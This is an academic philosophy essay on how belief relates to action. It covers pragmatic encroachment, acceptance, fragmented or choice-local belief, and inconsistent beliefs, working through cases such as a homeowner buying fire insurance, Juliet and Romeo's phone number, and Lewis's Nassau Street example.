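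For example, a traveller planning her journey to the airport may take it for granted that the traffic will be bad, and work back from her check-in time, although she thinks the roads will probably be clear. If a colleague offers her a small bet on the traffic that same morning, she won't take bad traffic for granted in deciding whether to bet. Her evidence is the same, but being wrong about the traffic would have much worse consequences for her journey than for the bet. Bratman holds that we may reasonably accept things we don't believe, and may also decline to accept some of what we believe. A juror, for instance, can set aside an inadmissible confession that she believes. He also distinguishes acceptance from supposition and pretence. The traveller acts on what she accepts, and actually leaves home early.

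People also have a kind of control over acceptance that they lack over belief. Fogal discusses a case in which a demon threatens to torture your family unless you believe that 2 + 2 = 5. You would have an excellent practical reason to believe it, but you couldn't simply decide to. People can, however, stop a belief from having its usual effects on their reasoning and actions for practical reasons. Fogal endorses Soter's account, on which acceptance consists mainly in blocking those effects and reasoning in line with something else.

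The distinction is useful, but the owner doesn't accept that her house will burn down either. Suppose the insurer raises the price to 2,500. Someone who took the fire for granted would still buy the cover, at almost any price up to 200,000. The owner declines, because 2,500 is more than her average loss of 2,000. In her calculation, she gave a weight of 99 per cent to the possibility that the house would survive, rather than setting it aside.

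A more timid owner might make it a rule to choose insurance as if a fire were certain, and she would then accept p in Bratman's sense. At a price of 1,500, both owners buy the cover and meet the two conditions, so meeting them isn't enough for either belief or acceptance. An owner may meet them only because the risk is large enough to act on.

### Finer options

Letting the owner buy partial cover, rather than only full cover or none, wouldn't help her show that she thinks a fire unlikely. If she could insure any fraction x of the house, she would pay 1,500x for the policy and lose 2,000(1 − x) on average from the uninsured part, a total of 2,000 − 500x. This is lowest when x = 1, so she would still insure the whole house.

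A different kind of option does help. Suppose that, instead of insurance, she could buy sprinklers for 300, which would limit fire damage to 60,000. The sprinklers would cost her 300 + 600 = 900 on average, so she would choose them over insurance. If she had observed that the house will burn, she would have chosen insurance, and if she had observed that it won't, she would have chosen neither. All three choices differ, so she has no belief either way, like the woman who wore a jacket because she was unsure about the rain. But whether an owner believes that her house will burn shouldn't depend on whether anyone sells sprinklers.

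One could try to remove this dependence by always testing with the finest possible options. Suppose the owner has to name a number x between 0 and 1, and incurs a penalty of (1 − x)² if the house burns and x² if it doesn't. If her credence in fire is c, her expected penalty is c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x², which is smallest when x = c. Her credence is 0.01, so she names 0.01. She would have named 1 after learning that the house will burn, and 0 after learning that it won't. By this test, she therefore believes neither that it will burn nor that it won't, and the same goes for anyone whose credence is neither 0 nor 1.

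This test counts only certainty as belief. To avoid that, we could count any answer of 0.95 or more as acting as though p. But then believing p would just be having a credence of at least 0.95 in it, and the two conditions would be a roundabout way of measuring credence.

### Belief and credence

On the threshold view, to believe p is to have a credence in p above some fixed number. Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, rejects this view for two reasons that he takes from Stalnaker. Any number seems arbitrary, since nothing important happens between a credence of 0.9786 and one of 0.9875. The view also lets people believe the premises of a valid argument without believing its conclusion. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and two isolated atoms each have a 0.92 chance of decaying within the hour. Someone who knows this counts as believing that the first atom will decay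 and that the second will. But the chance that both will decay is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85, so she doesn't count as believing that both will.

Economists have a stricter notion of belief that avoids the problem with conjunctions. Morris (1996), in *The logic of belief and belief change*, connects the logical properties of belief with properties of preferences, much as Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences. An agent has what Morris calls Savage-belief in p when her preferences among options never depend on their outcomes in situations where p is false. An owner who believed in this sense that her house would survive wouldn't care whether her insurance policy paid 200,000 or nothing after a fire.

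If an agent with consistent preferences Savage-believes p and Savage-believes q, she also Savage-believes "p and q". Let X and Y be any two options that have the same outcomes wherever p and q are both true, and let Z be an option that matches X wherever p is true and Y wherever p is false. X and Z differ only where p is false, so she is indifferent between them. Z and Y differ only where q is false, so she is indifferent between those too. Since her preferences are consistent, she is also indifferent between X and Y, as Savage-belief in "p and q" requires.

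If believing p requires that assuming p would change none of an agent's preferences, people believe very little. An agent who maximises expected value, and whose credence in not-p is above zero, will change her preferences on assuming p if the prize in not-p situations is big enough. Weatherson imagines a bet that wins him eternal life in paradise if a statue waves back at him through random quantum effects, and otherwise costs him a penny. He would take the bet, but he wouldn't if he assumed that the statue won't wave. By this strict standard he doesn't believe that it won't wave, although he plainly does.

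Weatherson's solution in 2005 is to count only the options that the agent really has and takes seriously. Nobody is offering him paradise. An agent believes p, on this proposal, when conditioning on p changes none of her preferences over those options. More exactly, for all options A and B and all propositions q that matter,

A is at least as good as B given q if, and only if, A is at least as good as B given both p and q

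where "at least as good" means "by the agent's own lights". The propositions that matter include those that the agent is currently considering, and those that she takes seriously and that bear on her choice. Weatherson's conditional preferences compare outcomes in which p is true. They don't report what the agent would prefer after learning p, so the guest who would lose his appetite on learning that his stew is horse is less of a problem for him than for the two conditions.

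In the insurance case, the owner prefers to buy cover, but given that the house won't burn, she prefers not to. So she doesn't believe that it won't burn. Given that it will burn, she still prefers to buy, which seems to imply, absurdly, that she believes it will burn. But suppose she also wonders whether the wiring is new, which would cut the chance of fire to 0.2 per cent and her average loss to 400. Given new wiring, she prefers not to buy, but given new wiring and a fire, she prefers to buy. Adding the proposition that the house will burn changes one of her conditional preferences, so she doesn't believe it.

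If no such question is on her mind, Weatherson has to rely on a separate requirement that her credence in p be above 1/2. He adds it to deal with propositions that make no practical difference. He believes that Julius Caesar had breakfast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon, but assuming this or its opposite changes none of Weatherson's preferences. Without the extra requirement, he would count as believing both. The two conditions would leave it undetermined whether he believes that Caesar had breakfast, whereas Weatherson can say that he does.

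### How stakes can remove a belief

On a preference-based account, an agent can lose a belief without any change in her evidence or her credence. Ross and Schroeder (2011) illustrate this with two cases in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*. Hannah makes three sandwiches and tells Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna in the middle and the almond butter on the right. In the first case, Low, Sarah's guest has no allergies and would love an almond butter sandwich. In the second, High, her guest is a nephew with a severe peanut allergy who slightly prefers almond butter to tuna. Sarah can recognise the tuna by looking, but she can't tell the other two apart.

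Suppose Sarah's credence that the sandwich on the right is almond butter is 0.99 in both cases, and that she can serve either that sandwich or the tuna. With invented values for the outcomes, her choices look like this:

| | It is almond butter | It is peanut butter | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich on the right, in Low | 10 | 5 | 9.95 |
| Sandwich on the right, in High | 10 | −10,000 | −90.1 |
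| Tuna, in either case | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In Low she serves the sandwich on the right, and assuming that it is almond butter doesn't change her preference. Both Weatherson's proposal and the two conditions imply that she believes it is almond butter. In High she serves the tuna, but she would prefer to serve the other sandwich given that it is almond butter. So on Weatherson's proposal she doesn't believe that it is almond butter. To believe it in High, she would need a credence above 0.9998.

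The result is stranger in High, where the two conditions imply that Sarah believes the sandwich on the right is not almond butter, although her credence in that is only 0.01. She serves the tuna, as she would have done after observing that the sandwich on the right is not almond butter, and she would have chosen differently after observing that it is. As in the insurance case, the conditions imply that someone who takes a precaution against an unlikely disaster believes the disaster will happen.

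Dorit Ganson's 2008 version deals with this better because it starts from what the agent generally does. Ross and Schroeder quote her as requiring a believer to be "willing to act as if p in all or most circumstances". Where the agent's credence is too low for that, Ganson says, "we simply fail to count as believing that p in those circumstances". So Sarah normally believes what Hannah told her, but not while feeding her nephew. The owner normally believes that her house will survive, but not while choosing insurance. She never believes that it will burn, because there are few circumstances in which she would act as if it will.

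Ross and Schroeder object that rational people don't gain or lose beliefs just because their preferences have changed, unless those preferences are evidence about the matter in question. They imagine Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam but wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. On the accounts they criticise, she would stop believing it as soon as someone offered her the bet. The stakes don't have to be high. If the tuna in Low were worth 9.96 instead of 8, Sarah would serve it and, on these accounts, would no longer believe that the other sandwich was almond butter, just because the tuna had become tastier.

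They also argue that someone who believes a falsehood is wrong about it, whereas someone who gives a falsehood a credence of 0.99 can say that she took no stand and only thought it very likely. This objection counts against every account on which a credence below 1 can amount to belief. It also helps explain what is wrong with the verdict in the insurance case, because nobody can tell the owner that she was wrong about the fire if the house is still standing in December.

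### Treating a proposition as true in reasoning

Ross and Schroeder propose that believing p involves an automatic disposition to treat p as true in reasoning. An agent treats p as true when she evaluates her options by the same procedure she would use given p. She can act as if p without treating p as true.

Their example is Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The Canal St. Express costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2, but it has an even chance of not stopping where he needs it to, and then he would have to pay a $5 fine. The Broadway train therefore costs him $4.50 on average, so he takes the Express. Suppose he also allows for a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. He now works through four possibilities instead of two, gets averages of $4.5002 for the Broadway train and $3.0003 for the Express,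 and again takes the Express. He acts as if the scanner will accept his ticket, because the Express is also the better choice if it does. But he doesn't treat it as true that the scanner will accept his ticket, because his calculation includes the possibility that it won't.

People need to treat some uncertain propositions as true because they couldn't finish deliberating if they allowed for everything that might go wrong. Ross and Schroeder add that people must be able to override this disposition, since otherwise Sarah would poison her nephew. In the case called High, she keeps her belief about the sandwich but stops relying on it when she thinks about what would happen if she were wrong. Stella likewise keeps her belief about steel. The owner who insures her house considers both the possibility of a fire and the possibility of no fire, and treats neither as settled, so buying the policy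 is no reason to say she believes her house will burn.

If they are right, no credence is sufficient for belief. Their character Quirin treats propositions as true when his credence in them is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but above that he becomes cautious and treats them as merely very probable. Nobody is quite like Quirin, but the example shows that how confident someone is and what they take for granted are separate facts about them. In later work, Schroeder defends this separation as the way to let stakes affect belief while keeping belief more stable.

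### Inputs and outputs

Weatherson has since changed his view, partly because of these arguments. In a chapter called *Belief*, he writes that he was wrong to identify beliefs by something computed from the outputs of deliberation (Weatherson 2024). He now holds that to believe something is to be willing to use it as an input to deliberation. One can often infer a perfectly rational agent's inputs from the outputs, but in other agents the two can diverge to any degree.

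He compares two Boston Red Sox fans, Sully and Mack, who each have a free choice between two bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win the World Series this year. Bet B pays $60 if this year's winners are the team that won in 2004, which was the Red Sox. Sully takes the 2004 result as given, sees that B can't do worse than A and may do better, and picks B. Mack wonders whether the Red Sox won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely, and also picks B.

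If either man had observed that another team won in 2004, he would presumably have picked A, so both meet the two conditions for believing that the Red Sox won that year. But only Sully uses it as a premise in his reasoning. On Weatherson's new theory, someone who believes p must be disposed to take p as given in at least one possible decision. She must also be disposed to give the same answer, for the same reasons, to any question that currently interests her, whether or not she is told to assume p. On this theory, while Mack is hesitating, he doesn't believe that the Red Sox won in 2004.

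The new theory also avoids a problem that Ross and Schroeder found in the old one. On the old theory, a credence just over 1/2 could be enough for belief when p made no difference to anything the agent cared about. Weatherson would therefore have counted as believing that the next roll of a die would land on 1, 2, 3 or 4, even though he knew the chance was only two in three. He now says he doesn't believe it, because there is no decision in which he would ignore 5 and 6.

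Weatherson still disagrees with Ross and Schroeder about Stella. If she keeps her belief about steel while considering the bet, she should conclude that she will win a penny and lose nothing by taking it. She would like a penny, yet she declines, so Weatherson thinks it more plausible that she has stopped believing. Ross and Schroeder can answer that she still has the belief but has stopped relying on it, so she never draws that conclusion. Both sides expect her to turn down the bet and then go back to trusting steel bridges, so they seem to disagree mainly about whether a disposition she has temporarily overridden should count as a belief.

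Weatherson allows that some people's beliefs don't respond to stakes in this way. His character Stubbie takes the same things for granted whatever the stakes, and even goes hiking with a Melbourne street directory. Stubbie is irrational, but he does believe what he relies on. Stakes may therefore matter more to what people should believe than to what they do believe. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, defend a view about what people should believe. As Fogal summarises it, practical considerations can decide between attitudes when the evidence permits more than one.

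Weatherson argues that if beliefs are inputs, much of what other philosophers call acceptance is belief that is very sensitive to a person's interests. He uses simple supply-and-demand models to think about a minimum price for alcohol but not about the minimum wage, and he says he believes the models when he uses them. This view fits his examples better than it fits the traveller. She takes bad traffic for granted while thinking the roads will probably be clear, and it would be odd to say that she believes both at once.

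The insurance case also shows how an agent's choice can mislead us about her inputs. A second owner has the same house, the same 1 per cent credence that it will burn and the same offer of cover, but she misplaces a decimal point, calculates her average loss as 200 and declines the cover. If she would have bought it after observing that the house will burn, and declined it after observing that it won't, the two conditions imply that she believes the house will survive and that the first owner believes it will burn. But both owners have the same view of the risk of fire, and their choices differ only because the second made an arithmetic error.

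## Belief that holds for some choices only

Whether the homeowner counted as believing that her house would burn depended on the prices she faced. But even when prices play no role, people act on a proposition in one choice and not in another because they can't always bring to mind what they know. One could describe such people as believing the proposition for some choices only.

A belief of this kind is choice-local, which means an observer attributes it relative to one decision or a limited set of decisions, not to the agent as a whole. The two conditions on their own yield only choice-local beliefs.

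### Juliet and Tom

Hoek's *Questions in Action* contains two cases of this sort. Juliet comes home and reads in a note that somebody called and sounded upset. A smudge covers all of the phone number except the last four digits, 6300. She recognises the number as Romeo's at once and goes to see him. Nobody answers the door, so she runs to a phone booth and dials 212-529, but she can't remember the last four digits.

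In the other case, a sphinx pins Tom to the ground and promises to make him rich if he can name an English word that ends in -MT. He thinks hard and gives up. That night he writes home that he never dreamt sphinxes were real, and he spells "dreamt" without trouble.

The classical belief-action principle does not settle whether Juliet believes that Romeo's number ends in 6300. If she does, she should have dialled it, and if she doesn't, it is hard to see why she went to his house. Hoek makes the problem more precise using dominance. One option p-dominates another if it is better in every situation where p is true, and someone generally disposed to act on p avoids p-dominated options in every decision. To predict Tom's spelling, a classical theorist has to attribute to him a belief entailing that "dreamt" ends in -MT. But in every situation where "dreamt" ends in -MT, saying "dreamt" to the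 sphinx is better than admitting defeat, so a theorist who attributes this belief to Tom wrongly predicts that he will say it.

Replacing belief with credence doesn't help. Suppose reaching Romeo has a utility of 100 for Juliet, walking to his house has a disutility of 20 and a phone call has a disutility of 1. Let c be her credence that his number ends in 6300. The walk is worthwhile if 100c is more than 20, which means c is above 0.2, and dialling 6300 is worthwhile if c is above 0.01. She takes the walk but doesn't dial, and no single credence is both above 0.2 and below 0.01. We also can't say she forgot the number on the way, because she would still recognise the digits if she saw them in the booth.

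The two conditions give the natural result for her decision at home. Let p be the proposition that Romeo's number ends in 6300. She goes to his house, which she would also have done after observing p but not after observing that p is false. So she believes p. But in the booth she hangs up. She would have dialled 6300 after observing p, but after observing only that p is false she would still have hung up, because 9,999 other endings would remain. Her choice matches a(not-p) and differs from a(p), so she counts as believing that Romeo's number does not end in 6300. By the same reasoning, she disbelieves each of the ten thousand possible endings, just as the player who declined to guess believed of each cup that the ball was not under it.

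This creates a contradiction between Juliet's two decisions, and it is also clearly wrong about her, because she isn't misinformed about the number. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz once failed to see that a chess move led to an easy checkmate, and he calls his problem "one of access, not ignorance". The same is true of Juliet's problem. Observing p would tell her something she already knows in another form, but it would change what she does. The two conditions therefore can't distinguish information an agent lacks from information she has but can't use in the choice at hand.

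The two conditions work better for a true story in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, which a friend told to the philosopher Andy Egan. The friend was watching a film at home when a storm cut off the power, so the friend went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same electricity. The friend would have stayed downstairs after observing that the computer had no power, and would have gone up after observing that it did. The two conditions therefore imply that, in this decision, the friend believed that the computer had power. That seems right, because going upstairs makes sense only for someone who expects the computer to work, even though the friend knew well how power cuts affect computers. The two conditions attribute a false belief to both the friend and Juliet, although the friend acted on a wrong answer and Juliet had no answer to act on.

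### Information indexed to conditions

The most direct way to treat these cases is to ask what information an agent has for a given purpose, rather than what information she simply has. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare memory to a phone book. An ordinary phone book listed entries by name, so finding out whose number was 545-3899 meant reading through hundreds of pages. Hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books, which listed the same entries by number.

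Their human example is Jack, who has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he groans, scratches his head and can't say. Elga and Rayo describe him with an access table, which pairs each kind of choice situation (an elicitation condition) with the information available to him in it:

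| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| He has a name and needs the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| He has an apartment and needs the name | Nothing relevant |

Given Jack's desires, we can predict his behavior from each row. If he wants to be helpful, he will redirect a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but he won't be able to greet her by name through her door. Information is "available" here if Jack can use it immediately, even if he had not already stored it in the form in which he uses it. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers who care only that their books ship quickly, whether from a warehouse or printed to order.

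Elga and Rayo argue that nobody can do without some such indexing. Jack would pass an exam whose only question was which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in, but fail one whose only question was the name of the person in 23-H. If we say simply that he believes Ogden lives in 23-H, we should expect him to pass both exams, and if we say that he doesn't, we should expect him to fail both. Some philosophers would say that he believes the proposition under one "mode of presentation" but not under another. Elga and Rayo regard this as indexing too, except that the index is attached to what Jack believes instead of to his believing it.

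A later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021), puts a full set of credences in each row. An agent in a given condition should choose the option with the highest expected value according to the credences in the row for that condition. This solves the numerical problem about Juliet. When she sees the digits 6300, her credence that they belong to Romeo's number is close to 1, and the walk is well worth 20. When she has only his name to go on, she might give each of the ten thousand endings a credence of 0.0001. Dialling any one of them then brings her 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 on average, and the call costs 1, so she hangs up. The ordinary agent of decision theory is one whose table has a single row.

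Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Egan prefers Seth Yalcin's revision, in which an agent has an atlas and steers by different maps on different occasions. This is fragmentation, the view that an agent has several bodies of information, each guiding only some of her behaviour. To describe her, we must also specify when she uses each map, since two people could have the same maps and use them on opposite occasions. Time and place alone do not always determine which map she uses. In an example Egan adapts from Stalnaker, Ron, a shrewd chess player, plays expertly in a common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. He needs one map for his moves and another for his advice, at the same time and in the same place. The two conditions already allow for this, because choosing a move and choosing what to say are separate decisions.

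Egan adds that a fragmented model must specify which evidence changes which map. If every observation changed every map, the maps would become more and more alike, and it would be hard to explain how someone could come to connect Romeo's name and number in only one direction.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek also holds that a belief guides only some choices, but he thinks the belief's content determines which ones. He defines a question as a partition of the set of possible situations, which is a division into groups, or cells, with each situation in exactly one cell. Each cell corresponds to a complete answer, and a set of cells is a partial answer. For Hoek, a belief consists of a question and an answer to it, so two beliefs can be true in exactly the same situations and still differ because they answer different questions.

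A decision raises a question if each option has the same value throughout each cell. In other words, a complete answer to the question is enough to work out how every option would turn out. Hoek illustrates this with a table that he takes from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, in which a dinner guest is choosing which wine to bring:

| | Chicken | Beef | Herring |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | −1 | 1 |
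| Red | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rosé | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The columns form a partition that represents the question of what's for dinner. Asking only whether dinner is chicken would be too coarse, because "no" covers both beef and herring, and white wine is worth −1 with one and 1 with the other. Asking what's for dinner and who cooked it would be finer than necessary, but the decision also raises that question, since a complete answer still determines all the values.

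Hoek replaces the classical principle with an inquisitive belief-action principle. In any decision that raises a question, someone who believes an answer to that question is disposed to avoid the options that are dominated given that answer. Suppose the guest believes, in answer to the question of what's for dinner, that it isn't beef. White is then better than red and rosé with either of the remaining dishes, so she brings white. If she believes only that it isn't herring, no wine is dominated, and the principle doesn't predict which she will bring.

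When Tom writes his letter, success depends only on how people spell "dreamt", so he faces that question, and he can answer it. With the sphinx he could also try "prompt" or "unkempt", and the value of those replies depends on how people spell other words. He therefore faces the question of which English words end in -MT, which he can't answer. Similarly, Juliet can answer the question she faces at home, whose number ends in 6300, but she can't say what the last four digits of Romeo's number are. Hoek finds support for this in ordinary speech. The sentence "Tom knows that dreamt ends in -MT" sounds false while the sphinx is waiting if we stress "dreamt", but true if we stress "-MT".

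Suppose instead that the sphinx gave Tom only two options, saying "dreamt" or saying nothing. The values of these options would depend only on whether "dreamt" ends in -MT, which Tom can settle from his knowledge of its spelling. So the theory also predicts that he would say "dreamt" and become rich, which is surely what would happen.

But the theory also links questions to one another, which creates a problem. One question is part of another if every complete answer to the larger question answers the smaller one, as "What month is it?" is part of "What date is it?" According to Hoek, anyone with a view on the larger question has a matching view on each part. Conversely, what they believe about a part carries over to every larger question on which they have a view. Whether "dreamt" ends in -MT is part of both of Tom's questions, and since he can spell the word, he believes that it does. If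 he had any view about which words end in -MT, it would therefore have to include "dreamt", so Hoek says that he has no view about which words do. Yet Tom would never have offered the sphinx "banana", even as a wild guess, and a natural explanation is that he had at least ruled that word out.

Hoek could reply that Tom never considers the sphinx's question as a whole. Tom tests words as they occur to him, and with each word he faces a separate question about its spelling. This plausibly describes racking one's brain, but it makes the question he faces depend on how he goes about choosing, whereas Hoek's definition derives it from the options and their values alone.

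### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, would neither attribute nor deny the disputed belief in cases like these. His closest example is Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month and immediately realises that he will need another route. He still drives towards the bridge the next morning and again the day after. He also forgets that his new route would take him past the dry cleaner's. Schwitzgebel calls this an in-between case of believing, because Ben has some of the dispositions that go with believing that the bridge is closed and lacks others.

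He compares such cases to a computer that is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. If his son wants to play games on it during a flight, he can say that it is stable. If a friend wants to print her dissertation, he can say that it isn't. Someone who wanted to give a careful general description would instead say when it is likely to crash.

Among the alternative accounts of choice-local belief, Schwitzgebel mainly targets the view that people like Ben switch from one belief to another as their circumstances change. He objects that this view leaves us with nothing to say about a person's overall attitude. Saying what someone believes, unlike saying whether she is jogging, doesn't require knowing what she is doing at the moment. If we attribute beliefs only in the course of particular choices, we can't say what Ben believes about the bridge while he is asleep.

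An access table isn't vulnerable in the same way, because it describes how Ben would act in each condition, and all of its rows apply to him even when he is asleep. So the defender of indexing and Schwitzgebel can agree about all of Ben's dispositions. Egan thinks it an interesting question how different the two accounts ultimately are. They differ most over what to say when someone asks, without mentioning any purpose, whether Ben believes that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel says that the question has no yes-or-no answer, while Elga and Rayo replace it with a question about a particular condition. The indexed answer is more helpful for Juliet. Saying that she is in between believing and not believing that Romeo's number ends in 6300 doesn't help us predict what she will do next unless we add that she can recognise the digits but can't recall them. Ben is a better case for Schwitzgebel,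 since he might make the right turn one morning and miss it the next for no reason that anyone could put into a table.

Schwitzgebel is also wary of saying that one part of a person believes something and another part doesn't. Anyone who takes this literally has to explain how the parts communicate and how much they duplicate one another.

### Do fragments explain anything?

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments doesn't refer to anything psychologically real. Psychologists divide memory into systems, and many think that memories about animals depend on a different system from memories about tools. But people can also retrieve one memory without retrieving others from the same system. A picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, though both belong to the system for animals. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may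 remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". If beliefs that come to mind under different circumstances are in different fragments, the boundaries between fragments won't match the divisions that psychologists have found.

Elga and Rayo accept that the rows of an access table needn't match any part of the mind. They compare the table to the credences of ordinary decision theory, which also describe an agent without describing the mechanism behind her choices. They imagine a bar full of aliens with radically different minds, two of whom might still have the same information for the same purpose. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes their approach from a rival one, on which people's beliefs are undivided and limited access comes from the way they process representations. A dispositional pragmatist can leave that dispute to psychologists, provided the table explains something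 about the choices.

Norby's second argument is that fragments don't help us predict what people do. A fragmentationist might propose the law that if you believe p, you will act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But in this context, a belief's being active just means that it guides what you do. The law then amounts to saying that you act as if p is true when you act as if p is true. Someone could avoid this by listing the actual circumstances that bring a belief into play, as psychologists try to do, but Norby thinks the list would then be enough to predict behavior, and we could drop the fragments.

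The charge of triviality succeeds against a theory that doesn't specify the circumstances. Jack's table does specify them, because an observer can tell whether he has a resident's name and needs the apartment number without first seeing what he does. A list of memory cues couldn't replace the table, since it might indicate when Jack will remember that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, but not what he will do about it. If he has a parcel for her, he will take it to 23-H, and if he owes her money, he may avoid that corridor. The same table entry, combined with different desires, covers both choices.

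It is harder to say how finely to divide the conditions. A table with enough rows could fit any behaviour, and it would then only repeat in a complicated way what the agent does. Hoek makes this objection to everyone who loosens the tie between belief and action, including those who say that Tom's disposition to act on his belief was present but masked. Mary's belief that beans will keep her healthy is a satisfying explanation of why she eats them every day only if we can expect the belief to guide her on ordinary days. If a man calmly sips his tea, we infer that he doesn't believe it is poisoned, but we couldn't infer this if people often failed to act on their beliefs. In Hoek's view, a theory that specifies the conditions separately from the content of a belief gives no way to tell whether the belief will guide action on a given occasion.

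Elga and Rayo reply that the conditions should be fine enough to account for as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, and coarse enough to allow a reasonably systematic description of them. Egan thinks that such constraints are urgently needed and that their form is still open. Because Elga and Rayo stay neutral about mechanisms, they cannot also require fragments to match the way the mind stores information. Their two requirements help us choose between tables once we know how someone behaves, but they help less when we first have to decide which row a new kind of situation belongs to.

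Hoek's theory does better here because anyone who knows the options and their values can work out which question a decision raises. But some differences in access don't depend on options or values. Elga and Rayo describe a crossword solver who has to fill in the blanks before M and T. She can't do it until the word "dreamt" comes to her attention, perhaps because someone nearby says it. Her options and their values are the same before and after, so she faces the same question. An access table can have two rows for her, one for when the word is salient and one for when it isn't. Hoek has to say that she acquired a new belief on hearing it. That is plausible if she remembers the answer afterwards, but less plausible for someone who can name the capital of Oregon whenever she sees its first three letters but never otherwise, since she would have to gain and lose the belief each time.

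Another of Norby's objections also applies to the two conditions. A fragmentationist can at least say that anyone who believes p will act as if p is true in some circumstances, but so will many people who don't believe it. For example, someone who hears "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat" may know that the tooth isn't gold but go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. Norby thinks the classical view can exclude this case, because a believer acts on p across a wide range of circumstances and the listener doesn't. He admits, though, that the classical view doesn't account for people who fail to use what they believe.

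A fragmentationist can distinguish the two by varying the incentives while keeping the condition fixed, which requires at least two choices. The listener will bet that the tooth isn't gold if someone offers him a small bet on it in the middle of the conversation, and Juliet will bet on Romeo if someone offers her a small bet on whose number ends in 6300. The listener stops acting on what he accepted once it no longer serves its purpose, whereas Juliet still acts on her belief. In the booth, however, no reward would help her produce the last four digits.

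### From one choice to the next

Suppose an observer knows only that Juliet met the two conditions for believing that Romeo's number ends in 6300 when she decided where to go. The observer can infer that she would not have gone to his house if she had learned at that point that his number ended differently. But the observer can't infer what she would do in the phone booth, because both dialling and hanging up are compatible with what she believed in the earlier decision. Even predicting that she would go to Romeo's again if she found the same note tomorrow requires assuming that her memory and desires won't change.

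How much one choice reveals about others depends on how the choices group together. Suppose that p matters to ten decisions and that in each of them someone may believe p, disbelieve it or do neither. If her attitude has to be the same in all ten, there are only 3 possible patterns, and a single decision reveals the rest. If the decisions fall into two groups, such as recognising a number and recalling it, there are 3² = 9 patterns, and one decision from each group reveals the other eight. If each decision is independent of the others, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns, and nine decisions reveal nothing about the tenth. (This count ignores changes in stakes, which can alter the verdict even within a group, as they did for the homeowner.)

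To make predictions, we need a way of grouping decisions that doesn't depend on knowing how the next one turns out. Hoek's links between questions can provide one. Suppose a stranger in the phone booth, who has never heard of Romeo, offers to finish dialling with 6300, and Juliet can only accept or hang up. The value of accepting depends on whether Romeo's number ends in 6300. This question is part of the question of whose number ends in 6300, which she could answer at home, so she should accept. Elga and Rayo can make the same prediction if they put the two decisions in one row on the grounds that she has the digits in front of her both times. The two conditions don't support this prediction without one of these ways of connecting the decisions.

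The groups also have to last for some time and change in predictable ways when the agent learns something. If Romeo tells Juliet that his number now ends in 6301, she may recognise the new digits the next time she sees them but still be unable to recall them in a phone booth. An observer who assumed that the news would change every group at once would wrongly expect her to dial the new number.

Someone who says that Juliet believes the proposition, without mentioning any choice, still has to decide how many of the groups must agree. The classical principle requires them all to agree, so by that standard neither Juliet nor Jack has the belief. Schwitzgebel's treatment of the computer suggests a looser standard that varies with the purpose of the person asking. Someone who needs a volunteer to ring Romeo would be right to say that Juliet doesn't know how his number ends, while someone who has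 found a scrap of paper with 6300 on it would be right to say that she does.

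## Inconsistent beliefs across choices

Under the two conditions, a person can believe p in one decision and not-p in another. This was true of the homeowner, even though a single credence explained both why she insured the house and why she left her valuables in it. It is harder to say what people believe when no single credence can explain their choices.

In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis describes three inconsistent beliefs he once held: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs had been true, the street and the railway would have been at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees apart, and so not roughly parallel.

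Egan describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. If you ask him which way is north, he points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the track when he is on the train. To get from the street to the railway, or back, he sets off at right angles to whichever he is on.

Suppose for simplicity that the street and the railway can each run only north–south or east–west, and let p be the proposition that the railway runs north–south. On the train he points along the track. He would have done the same after observing p, and he would have pointed across the track after observing not-p, so he believes p. On Nassau Street he points across the street. If he had observed p there, he would have pointed along the street, because he takes the two to be parallel and would have concluded that the street runs north–south too. If he had observed not-p, he would have pointed across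 it, as he in fact did, so on Nassau Street he believes not-p. The proof that nobody can believe both p and not-p in one decision doesn't rule this out, because these are two decisions.

### Rationality as a condition of belief

One argument against describing anyone as believing both a proposition and its negation appeals to the purpose of attributing beliefs. We say that a man believes it is about to rain because this makes sense of his carrying an umbrella, given that he wants to stay dry. If we could add that he also believes it is not about to rain, we could have made equally good sense of his leaving the umbrella at home. The two attributions together would fit whatever he did, so they would not explain why he took the umbrella.

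Donald Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, holds that having a mind requires a degree of rationality. To understand a stranger, we have to work out what she means and what she believes at the same time. Davidson thinks we can do this only by assuming that her beliefs are mostly true and mostly consistent, which he calls the principle of charity. He also thinks that a belief's identity depends partly on its relations to other beliefs. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, quotes Davidson's example of someone who supposedly believes that it is about to rain and that if it rains it pours, but doesn't believe that it is about to pour. It would be hard to maintain that this person really believes it is about to rain.

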